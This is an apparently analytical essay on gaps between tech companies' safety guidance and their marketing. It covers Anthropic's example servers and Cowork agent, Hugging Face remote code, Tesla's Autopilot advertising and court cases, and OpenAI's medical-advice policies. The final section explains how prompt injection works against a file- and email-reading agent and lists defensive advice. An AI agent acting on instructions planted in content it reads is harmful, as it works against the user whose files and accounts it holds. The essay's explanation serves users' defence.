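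Anthropic could also point to the specification's second defence, having a person confirm each sensitive action. In Trend Micro's support desk example, someone asked to approve emailing customer records to a stranger might well refuse. But the specification only recommends this step, and a reference server cannot make the client application include it. People who approve many requests in a row may also stop reading them. A server that checks its inputs protects users even when they aren't paying attention.

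Labeling a server as an example can excuse slow performance or missing features, but it should not excuse breaking a "must" in the standard the example is meant to teach. The SQLite and Git servers directly contradicted the specification, which was published for the same developers at the same time. If Anthropic did not want to repair the SQLite server, it could at least have described the SQL injection flaw at the top of the archived code. The archive's notice disclaims security in general but does not mention that flaw.

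### Sample code that runs downloaded programs

On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, the warning and the example usually have different authors. Most models there are files of numbers that standard software already knows how to run. Models with unusual designs also need their own program code, and to load one a user has to write:

`trust_remote_code=True`

With that setting, the software downloads code from the model's repository and runs it with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. A malicious uploader, or an attacker who has taken over the uploader's account, gets that access too.

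Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that 36,697 of the 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%, contained custom code of this kind. The total across five model-sharing sites was around 45,000. They did not count how many model pages show sample code with the setting switched on, although a working example for a model with custom code would normally need it.

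So far, the danger is mostly potential. One scanning tool flagged possible security weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were minor. Another tool searched for known malicious patterns and found mainly harmless signs, such as unusual file formats.

Hugging Face warns about the setting in its documentation and in banners on the site, and it scans uploads for malware. However, Siddiq and colleagues found that the code snippets on model pages contained no warning, so a programmer who copies one gets the setting without the warning. In some of the roughly 600 online discussions the researchers read, developers thought the setting only allowed them to load descriptive information about a model.

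The model's developer writes the sample and Hugging Face writes the warning, so neither has contradicted itself unless the developer has published similar advice. The model may not load without the setting, but the developer could still make the sample safer by fixing the exact version of the code to download, so that later tampering would not reach people who use it. Hugging Face could probably add a warning automatically wherever the setting appears in a snippet. Anthropic had an easier job in the first half of 2025, when it controlled both the specification and the servers.

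## Tesla: the owner's manual and the advertising

Tesla, like Anthropic with its example servers, wrote both the guidance and the material that conflicts with it. In its owner's manuals, Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and stay ready to take over. In videos, product pages and posts, it has shown or described cars that need much less from the driver. Since 2024, a federal regulator, a California agency and a Florida jury have each faulted Tesla over its driver assistance. Tesla is challenging the California and Florida decisions in court.

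### What the driver has to do

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. Autopilot holds a set speed, slows for the car in front and steers within a lane. FSD costs more, and Tesla has extended it over the years to handle turns, traffic lights and whole routes. Engineers class both as Level 2 systems, meaning the car steers and controls its speed, but a human has to supervise it throughout and remains responsible for the driving.

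Tesla told Autopilot users in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. It says Full Self-Driving (FSD) does not make the car autonomous and needs an attentive driver who can act immediately.

By late 2024 Tesla had removed FSD's reminder to hold the wheel, though the car still tracked the driver's eyes, according to *NHTSA*, a report by the fan site TeslaMagz on the dispute with the regulator. The report also quotes Tesla's website, which described Autopilot as "intended to be used only with a fully attentive driver".

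This is better guidance than Microsoft's line about important advice, because a driver knows exactly what it requires and Tesla repeats it on the car's screen.

### The 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through Silicon Valley while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. An opening caption said he was "only there for legal reasons" and added, "The car is driving itself."

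Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had testified about how the company made the video. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, he said that engineers mapped the route in advance and that drivers had to take over during practice runs. The car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy in 2016.

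That explanation affects whether the video counts as a gap between Tesla's marketing and its safety guidance. Strictly, the Autopilot manual and the video described different products, since the manual covered the software customers had and the video showed a prototype of something else. But Tesla was already charging customers for Full Self-Driving, and the caption was in the present tense. Buyers could not tell from the video that the software it showed was not for sale.

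A simpler case came two years later, in December 2018, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took his hands off the wheel of a Model 3 on Autopilot during an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The manual prohibited this, and Musk was using the product that customers had, so he directly contradicted Tesla's own guidance in front of millions of people.

Appearances like this matter more at Tesla than they would at most carmakers. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches buyers through its website, YouTube, sales events and Musk's personal Twitter account, according to a passage about a customer lawsuit quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025).

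### NHTSA compares the posts with the manual

In the spring of 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, compared Tesla's guidance with its publicity. Tesla briefed the agency in April on a free trial of FSD. The company stressed that it told people to stay vigilant and in full control in its manual, on the car's display and in a YouTube video, according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*.

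NHTSA official Gregory Magno then looked at what Tesla was posting on X, the former Twitter. In an email the following month, Magno listed seven posts or reposts by Tesla's account that implied the car could drive itself. Magno wrote that the account had endorsed posts that "exhibit disengaged driver behavior". The agency made the email public on 8 November. (Reuters dates it 14 May, in Shepardson (2024), *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*, while Bloomberg News' *NHTSA Warned Tesla Months Before Self-Driving Probe* has 15 May.)

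KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts* describes two of the seven posts. In one, Tesla reposted a story about a person who used FSD to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. The other showed a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event. NHTSA told Tesla that its posts "conflict with its stated messaging" about the driver staying in control, and asked the company to revisit its communications.

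Tesla met with NHTSA in May and said that the manual and other materials tell drivers the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant. It had told the agency the same thing in April. The response did not address the agency's complaint that the posts conflicted with those instructions.

Tesla's repost of the heart attack story directly contradicted its owner's manual, because both addressed the same drivers about the same product in the same months. The manual requires the driver to be ready to take over if the car makes a mistake, which someone having a heart attack is very unlikely to be able to do. Tesla could have said that customers had written the original posts, and that a man having a heart attack may have had no better option. Both points defend the customer better than they defend Tesla, which chose to show the story to its followers.

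NHTSA's email was a request and carried no penalty. In October 2024 the agency opened a separate investigation into 2.4 million Teslas with FSD after four collisions in poor visibility, one of them fatal. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million vehicles and 58 incidents and focused on cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes.

The email does not seem to have changed Musk's habits much. In early December 2025, he wrote on X that drivers using the newest version of FSD could text at the wheel, depending on the traffic around them. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state.

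### Whether a name changes what drivers believe

This would matter less if drivers ignored the publicity and learned from the car. Several studies have tested the narrower question of whether a system's name affects what people think it can do.

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of 2,005 drivers. Researchers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, picked at random from five, without naming the carmaker or describing the technology. About 800 drivers considered each name. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was no higher than 33% for any other name, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

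Tesla objected that the respondents were not representative of its owners or of people who had used Autopilot. It added that if the IIHS disliked the name, "presumably they are equally opposed to the name 'Automobile'."

Tesla had a point about the sample. Many respondents had probably also heard of Autopilot from the news, so their answers may reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the word. But many owners also misunderstand the system. In 2022 the IIHS surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The figure was 53% for Super Cruise and only 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which is hard to explain by the name alone. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that may mislead people more than a name does.

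An experiment can separate these influences better than a survey can. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of an American motoring organization, published one in 2020 with 90 participants. All of them learned about the same system, but half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and half "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group also thought the system could do more and were more willing to do other things while it drove.

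However, the researchers changed the training along with the name. They told the AutonoDrive group mostly about what the system could do and the DriveAssist group mostly about its limits, so the differences in belief may not be due to the name alone. This matters little for judging Tesla, because real buyers also get the name and the enthusiastic description together.

The evidence is good enough to say that product names and sales pitches change what people believe about these systems. The evidence on how many of those people then drive differently is much weaker.

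### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can stop a company from selling cars in the state. Two campaign groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked the DMV to investigate Tesla's Autopilot marketing. In 2021, the DMV began the investigation that led to the case. It filed its first accusation in July 2022 and later amended it.

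The case concerned statements Tesla made from May 2021, mainly on its website. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) lists them as the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence about a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The website also carried a disclaimer that the current features needed active supervision. In its first accusation, the DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the labels and did not make up for them.

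Tesla (2023) denied every allegation in a formal reply that December and raised several defences. It argued on free speech grounds that California's law on how carmakers describe driver assistance was invalid because it would restrict truthful statements, and that Tesla's own statements were truthful. It also argued that the case should go to a jury.

The company also blamed the DMV for waiting to act. It said the agency had looked into Tesla's advertising in 2014 and twice in 2017 and had taken no action. In 2016 the DMV drafted a rule that treated "self-driving" and "auto-pilot" as claims that a car was autonomous, then deleted those words from the final version. Tesla said it had relied on this "implicit approval".

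Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026) mocks this argument as a time limit on misleading the public. That is a little unfair, because a company that sees a regulator consider banning a word and decide against it has some reason to think the word is allowed. But the argument covers only the names. Tesla began using the "no action required" sentence in 2021, years after the inquiries it cited, and nobody at the DMV had approved it.

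An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November, and the DMV adopted the decision's findings on 16 December.

The judge treated the two names differently, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an account by an outlet that is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing but quotes the decision at some length:

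- "Autopilot" was not plainly false. Tesla has long said that the word refers to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. But the judge found that a reasonable person could think a car on Autopilot did not need constant attention, and placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity.
- "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally.
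- The sentence about "no action required" was, Tesla said, a statement about the future. The judge pointed out that Tesla had written it in the present tense.

The judge also considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing. Tesla defended the FSD name by arguing that no reasonable buyer could believe it. This was an odd defence for a product that Tesla charged thousands of dollars for, because it leaves the purpose of the name unclear.

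The proposed penalty was a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV softened it by permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing licence and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. The judge declined to order refunds because the case had not established how much money customers had lost.

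Tesla complied. It had already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) describes this as a rebranding to "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". Tesla also stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000, leaving only the $99 monthly subscription. On 17 February the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either licence.

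By then Tesla had sued, asking a Los Angeles court in a complaint dated 13 February to throw out the decision, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Tesla argued that the DMV had never proved that customers were confused about whether the car needed a driver. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert in the DMV case found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, which may weaken that argument. A court must also settle the free speech argument, because California's constitution does not let a state agency strike down a statute.

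Customers who sued for their money have done less well than the DMV. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (Law360). A company that ran one national television advertisement would have found that argument harder to make. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

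### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

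Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told the jury that even the name Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to a news report republished by Value the Markets as *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla blamed McGee, saying he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

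In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million. The punitive damages are additional, and Tesla alone is liable for them. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million before the trial.

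Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It objected, among other things, that jurors had heard Musk's public claims about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber, a business lobby, objected to what it saw as a new duty on carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or else limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot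 crash verdict*. Tesla's share of the compensation is $42.6 million, so the limit would be about $128 million.

The verdict is weaker evidence about advertising than the California decision is. The jurors heard about Musk's claims and the Autopilot name, but also about the car's design, including whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on a road like that one. The software allowed it although the manual advised against it. The total doesn't show how much of the blame the jurors assigned to the marketing.

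### Warnings, drivers and safety statistics

Tesla's main defence in all these disputes has been that it warns people. Besides the warnings in the manual, the car shows warnings on its screen and repeatedly alerts a driver who seems inattentive. A warning that appears while someone is driving is more useful than one in a document that most owners never finish, so Tesla's position is much stronger than that of a developer who puts its caveats only on a policy page.

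The warnings have not satisfied regulators. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more alerts, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. By the time NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It also said the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

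Tesla has had more success arguing that the driver is responsible. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023, in cases over an injury in Los Angeles and a death near Riverside. Even the Miami jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) uses this to argue that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". The appeals court may agree that $200 million is too much. But a driver can be careless and also have been misled about how much care the car needed, and the jury's split sensibly reflects both.

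Tesla also cites its safety record. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with one for every 1.29 million miles driven in Teslas without it. This comparison overstates Autopilot's advantage because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age and found that most of the advantage disappeared. The figures also come from people who were, at least in theory, following the manual's rules and watching the road, so they can't support a post in which nobody is watching it.

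## OpenAI: medical advice in policy and in product launches

OpenAI's contract terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness, but its launches have featured patients who used ChatGPT to understand a biopsy report and to decide about cancer treatment. The conflict is milder than Tesla's, because the patients also had doctors and OpenAI usually prints its warning on the same page as its promise. The worst lapse came at the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman spoke of "life-saving diagnosis". OpenAI also worded one of its rules so loosely that, read literally, it barred ordinary people from much of what the company invited them to do.

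### The written rules and whom they bind

OpenAI's usage policy has dealt with medical advice in at least four ways:

| In force | What it prohibits | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2023 | "Telling someone that they have or do not have a certain health condition" | Anyone using the models |
| Until 29 October 2025 | Tailored medical advice without "review by a qualified professional" and disclosure that AI was used | Developers, and possibly ChatGPT users |
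| From 29 October 2025 | "Provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | Everyone |
| Since 20 November 2026 | "Building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of that kind, without such involvement | Those who build or offer tools |

DAO AI's *Usage policies*, an undated copy, contains the first version. That version also banned instructions on how to cure or treat a condition, which made it much stricter than any later version.

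The second was awkward for anyone building a chatbot for patients. In *API usage policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer asked how a professional could possibly review private messages as they streamed. A contributor reported that OpenAI's lawyers had been fine with their app but did not think a disclaimer was good enough. The thread treats this as a rule for developers, but TechYes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, a copy of a report from The Verge, describes a similar rule in the policy for ChatGPT, so the rule may have covered ordinary users too.

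In October 2025 OpenAI merged its separate policies into one for all its products. The third wording appears in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed that November. The betting platform Kalshi then posted on X that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was "not true". CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reports that the company told a Canadian broadcaster much the same, adding that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson agreed that nothing would change for people typing questions and described the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

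Kalshi was wrong about the product, but its reading of the sentence was understandable. Taken literally, the policy prohibited users from asking ChatGPT whether to stop taking a drug, because they would be using it for the "provision" of tailored medical advice with no professional involved. OpenAI plainly did not mean this, and there is no sign that it ever enforced the rule that way.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), fixes the problem by adding the word "others". The rule no longer covers a patient asking about their own symptoms, but it does cover a company that sells a symptom checker. That company also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI did not draw attention to the correction. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes, and the new wording is not among them unless it comes under "requirements for high-stakes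 uses". A separate rule still requires everyone to get human review before automating high-stakes medical actions.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a second contractual document, apply to both individuals and businesses. The version updated on 13 November 2026 rules out "diagnosis or treatment" of any illness as an intended use of the company's services. OpenAI used nearly the same words about a consumer product in January 2026, but it is unclear whether the sentence was already in the terms when GPT-5 came out. Such wording warns users and also helps keep ChatGPT out of the stricter rules for medical devices, which apply to tools designed for diagnosis and treatment, as The Verge News explains.

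OpenAI gives hospitals more specific instructions. It began selling ChatGPT for Healthcare to medical institutions in January 2026, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). Under the service terms, users must verify its output and may not rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient. They also must not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. This guidance is good because doctors can follow it, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence about diagnosis and treatment in the same document, since most decisions about a patient concern diagnosis or treatment.

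### The cancer patient at the GPT-5 launch

At the GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025, Altman interviewed an OpenAI employee and his wife, who had received three cancer diagnoses within a week at age 39. According to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine transcript of the event, she opened a biopsy report alone and understood only the words "invasive carcinoma". She put a screenshot into ChatGPT, which explained the report in plain language. When she reached her doctor three hours later, she was ready to discuss what to do next.

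Her doctors later disagreed about whether she should have radiation and left the choice to her, so she consulted ChatGPT again. She said its breakdown matched what the doctors had told her but was more thorough than anything that could fit in a 30-minute consultation, and that it helped her reach a decision she felt confident in. These conversations were with earlier models. The couple had since tried GPT-5 on the same biopsy report and liked that it suggested questions for the doctor.

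In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". The company suggested thinking of it as a partner that helps people understand results, prepare questions and "weigh options as you make decisions". The patient's story closely matches that advice, so the two do not conflict. Her story did not conflict with the usage policy of the time either, even if the policy covered ordinary users, because several doctors had examined her and explained her options.

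The doctors had stepped back by the time she decided, and apparently nobody qualified checked what ChatGPT told her about radiation. This is a fair worry about the practice. But patients whose doctors disagree have to get help from somewhere, and her doctors had at least given her something to check the answer against.

Altman's introduction to the health segment is harder to defend. He told viewers that people got everyday care advice from ChatGPT "or sometimes even a life-saving diagnosis". He did not say that a doctor should confirm such a diagnosis, and nobody else in the segment mentioned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This is a dropped caveat, because acting on a chatbot's diagnosis of a serious illness is acceptable only if a professional confirms it. The remark would contradict the current service terms.

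Altman also compared GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". This does not contradict OpenAI's current rule against customers implying that an AI holds professional credentials, because OpenAI added the rule 15 months after the launch and a PhD is not a medical licence. However, a company that used Altman's line for a health chatbot today would risk breaking the rule. The comparison was still generous, since GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the hard portion of HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI had built with about 250 physicians.

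Press coverage focused more on the treatment decision than on the qualifications around it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare* reported that ChatGPT had helped the patient decide about radiation, and said more consumers might come to rely on the chatbot for treatment decisions.

### ChatGPT Health and later marketing

Five months later, OpenAI worded its claims more carefully. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. The post describes the product as designed "to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In its modest sample questions, users ask how their cholesterol is trending and whether ChatGPT can summarize their latest blood tests before an appointment. Both the product description and the sample questions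 are consistent with the rule on diagnosis and treatment.

The usage policy is more of a problem because, at the time, it still barred everyone from obtaining tailored advice that requires a licence unless a professional was appropriately involved. The main attraction of ChatGPT Health was that its answers drew on the user's own records, which made them highly tailored. OpenAI could reply that explaining a blood test does not require a licence. This works for the sample questions, but someone who learns that a result is abnormal will naturally ask what to do about it, and answering that may require a licence.

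The launch post is therefore a mild case of a dropped caveat. OpenAI told people the product would not replace their doctor, but not that its policy required a professional to be involved in some of the conversations the product invited. OpenAI resolved the conflict in November 2026, ten months after the launch, by narrowing the rule. Microsoft had promised to handle Copilot's "entertainment purposes" clause the same way.

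OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature's 23 July release to American adults. Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the feature's separate space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks permission each time, but users can turn the prompts off. The post includes a testimonial from a user who had turned a scattered medical history into a timeline and summaries to share with a physical therapist. The testimonial is consistent with OpenAI's guidance, which warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

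OpenAI has also promoted medical uses through its Forum, which hosts talks for its user community:

- In March 2026 it posted OpenAI Forum's *From Terminal to Turnaround* (2026), subtitled "How GitLab's Co-Founder Leveraged ChatGPT in His Cancer Fight". The title implies that ChatGPT had some part in reversing a terminal illness, which fits badly with a product not intended for treatment. A title has no room for conditions, however, so it is too little to count as a gap.
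- In August it advertised OpenAI Forum's *Building a Personal Health Operating System* (2026), a talk by an AI researcher with a brain tumour who also helps families organize their health information. The announcement describes these families as navigating care "alongside their physicians", so it keeps the caveat.

### How good the advice is

OpenAI's best argument is that people will ask health questions anyway, and many of them cannot see a doctor soon or for long. Ashley Alexander, its vice president of health products, made this case to reporters in July 2026, saying that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that patients must often make sense of the rest by themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported her remarks and OpenAI's figure that more than 300 million people a week ask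 ChatGPT about health.

Some of the better evidence of benefit comes from Kenya. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that read their notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

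OpenAI worked on the study with Penda, so it was not independent. A more important limitation is that a trained clinician saw every patient and decided what to do with the warnings. The result is therefore good evidence for using AI with a professional involved, as OpenAI asks in its policy, but much weaker evidence for patients using ChatGPT alone at home.

For consumer use, OpenAI relies mainly on its own tests. It asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. However, a panel judging written answers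 cannot see whether a user left out a symptom or misread the reply.

An outside evaluation was much less favorable. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave the product 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than emergency care 52% of the time in cases that doctors considered emergencies. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

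In July 2026 Alexander said that OpenAI's latest GPT-5 models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time, a very different figure from the outside test's. Both could be right, because OpenAI had released better models since that test and such scores depend heavily on how many borderline cases the testers include. But OpenAI chose the cases behind the 99%, so it would be worth having the outside team repeat its test on the newer models.

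Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for life-threatening blood clots in the lungs (Hansen, *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). His complaint also cites OpenAI's public statements about the model, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026). Asked about the case, Alexander said it was an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions, and stressed that ChatGPT was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That answer is less convincing because Altman had praised ChatGPT for diagnosis in front of a launch audience.

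### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech transcription model, in 2022 for anyone to download and use. In the model card, OpenAI disclosed that Whisper sometimes produced text nobody had spoken and recommended against using it in high-risk settings, such as decisions where inaccuracy could have serious consequences. Other companies used it in such settings despite this clear warning.

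For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because Whisper had added violence or made up facts about a person. A medical appointment is much longer than one of these clips, so Whisper has many more chances to invent text.

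In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were using Whisper despite the warning. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had a note-taking tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. (Hilke Schellmann, one of the two reporters, was also an author of *Careless Whisper*.) Nabla said it knew about the invented text and was working on it. It had adapted the model for medical speech, so the 1% figure may not apply to its product, and it required clinicians to approve each note. But it deleted the original recordings, so doctors could not check a doubtful sentence against the audio.

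This was downstream use by another company, Nabla, which chose to apply OpenAI's Whisper model in a setting that OpenAI had advised against and sold the tool. The model card was only advice, because Whisper's open licence allows almost any use. OpenAI's own conduct was consistent with its warning, so the case does not meet the definition of a gap. Anthropic's example servers were different because the company's own code broke its rule.

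OpenAI has since released newer transcription models and started selling to hospitals itself. By June 2026 it offered ChatGPT for Clinicians and OpenAI for Healthcare, which help medical professionals with documentation and other tasks. OpenAI may therefore be the company that sold the hospital the tool if invented text now turns up in a patient's record. It tells ChatGPT for Healthcare users to verify the output, as Nabla did with its notes.

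## Anthropic and OpenAI: personal agents with access to files and email

Anthropic tells users of Cowork, its agent for office work, to avoid giving it access to sensitive files "like financial documents", but on the product page it suggests pointing Cowork at a folder of budget files. OpenAI advises users against giving an agent broad instructions about their email, yet it sells a personal agent, Dots, that can act on its own initiative. Both companies have added defences since they first gave this advice, but attack tests published in 2026 suggest that the advice still applies.

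### What Cowork can reach

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 for people who don't write code. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork*, the user picks a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Claude can also browse the web and use connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail and Slack. If nothing else works, it can operate the user's screen directly, which Anthropic calls computer use. Users can schedule tasks to run while they are away. Since October 2026, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers and reached the user's own files through a desktop app.

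The main safety guidance is a help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. In the copy of 23 October 2026, and again in the copy of 24 November, Anthropic explains that a prompt injection needs two things to succeed. Claude must be able to read something an outsider wrote, and it must be able to take an action that could hurt the user. Most of the advice is about limiting one or the other:

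- Avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information, and consider making a separate working folder for Claude.
- Don't schedule tasks that use sensitive files, send messages on your behalf or make purchases.
- Don't use Claude's browsers to manage sensitive information.
- Switch to "Manually approve" when a task involves sensitive files or accounts, or when a mistake would be hard to undo.

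Cowork has two other approval modes. In "Automatically approve", Claude screens its own actions and blocks any it considers unsafe. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks Claude's actions.

This is good guidance. An office worker could follow it without knowing how the attacks work, and Anthropic gives its reasons.

### Checking the examples against the advice

Anthropic advertises the same abilities on two pages. *Claude Cowork* (copy of 2 December 2026) is the product page, and *Give Claude more* (copy of 19 September) promotes the product Anthropic is making by combining Cowork with its ordinary chatbot.

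| What Anthropic promotes | What Anthropic advises | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling a folder of budget files (2 December) | Avoid giving access to sensitive files "like financial documents" | A gap if the budget is sensitive |
| Drafting pay letters from salary data (19 September) | The same, and be cautious with personal records | Direct contradiction |
| A standing task that posts to a team channel and reminds colleagues (19 September) | Don't schedule tasks that send messages on your behalf | Direct contradiction |
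| A weekly marketing deck, saved for review (2 December) | Schedule low-risk tasks first and check each result | Consistent |
| Importing cookies to stay signed in (2 December) | Be deliberate about sites where you're signed in | Dropped caveat |
| A first review of incoming contracts (2 December) | Don't use computer use for contracts | Consistent |
| "Deleting anything needs your approval" (2 December) | This protection does not cover computer use | Dropped caveat |

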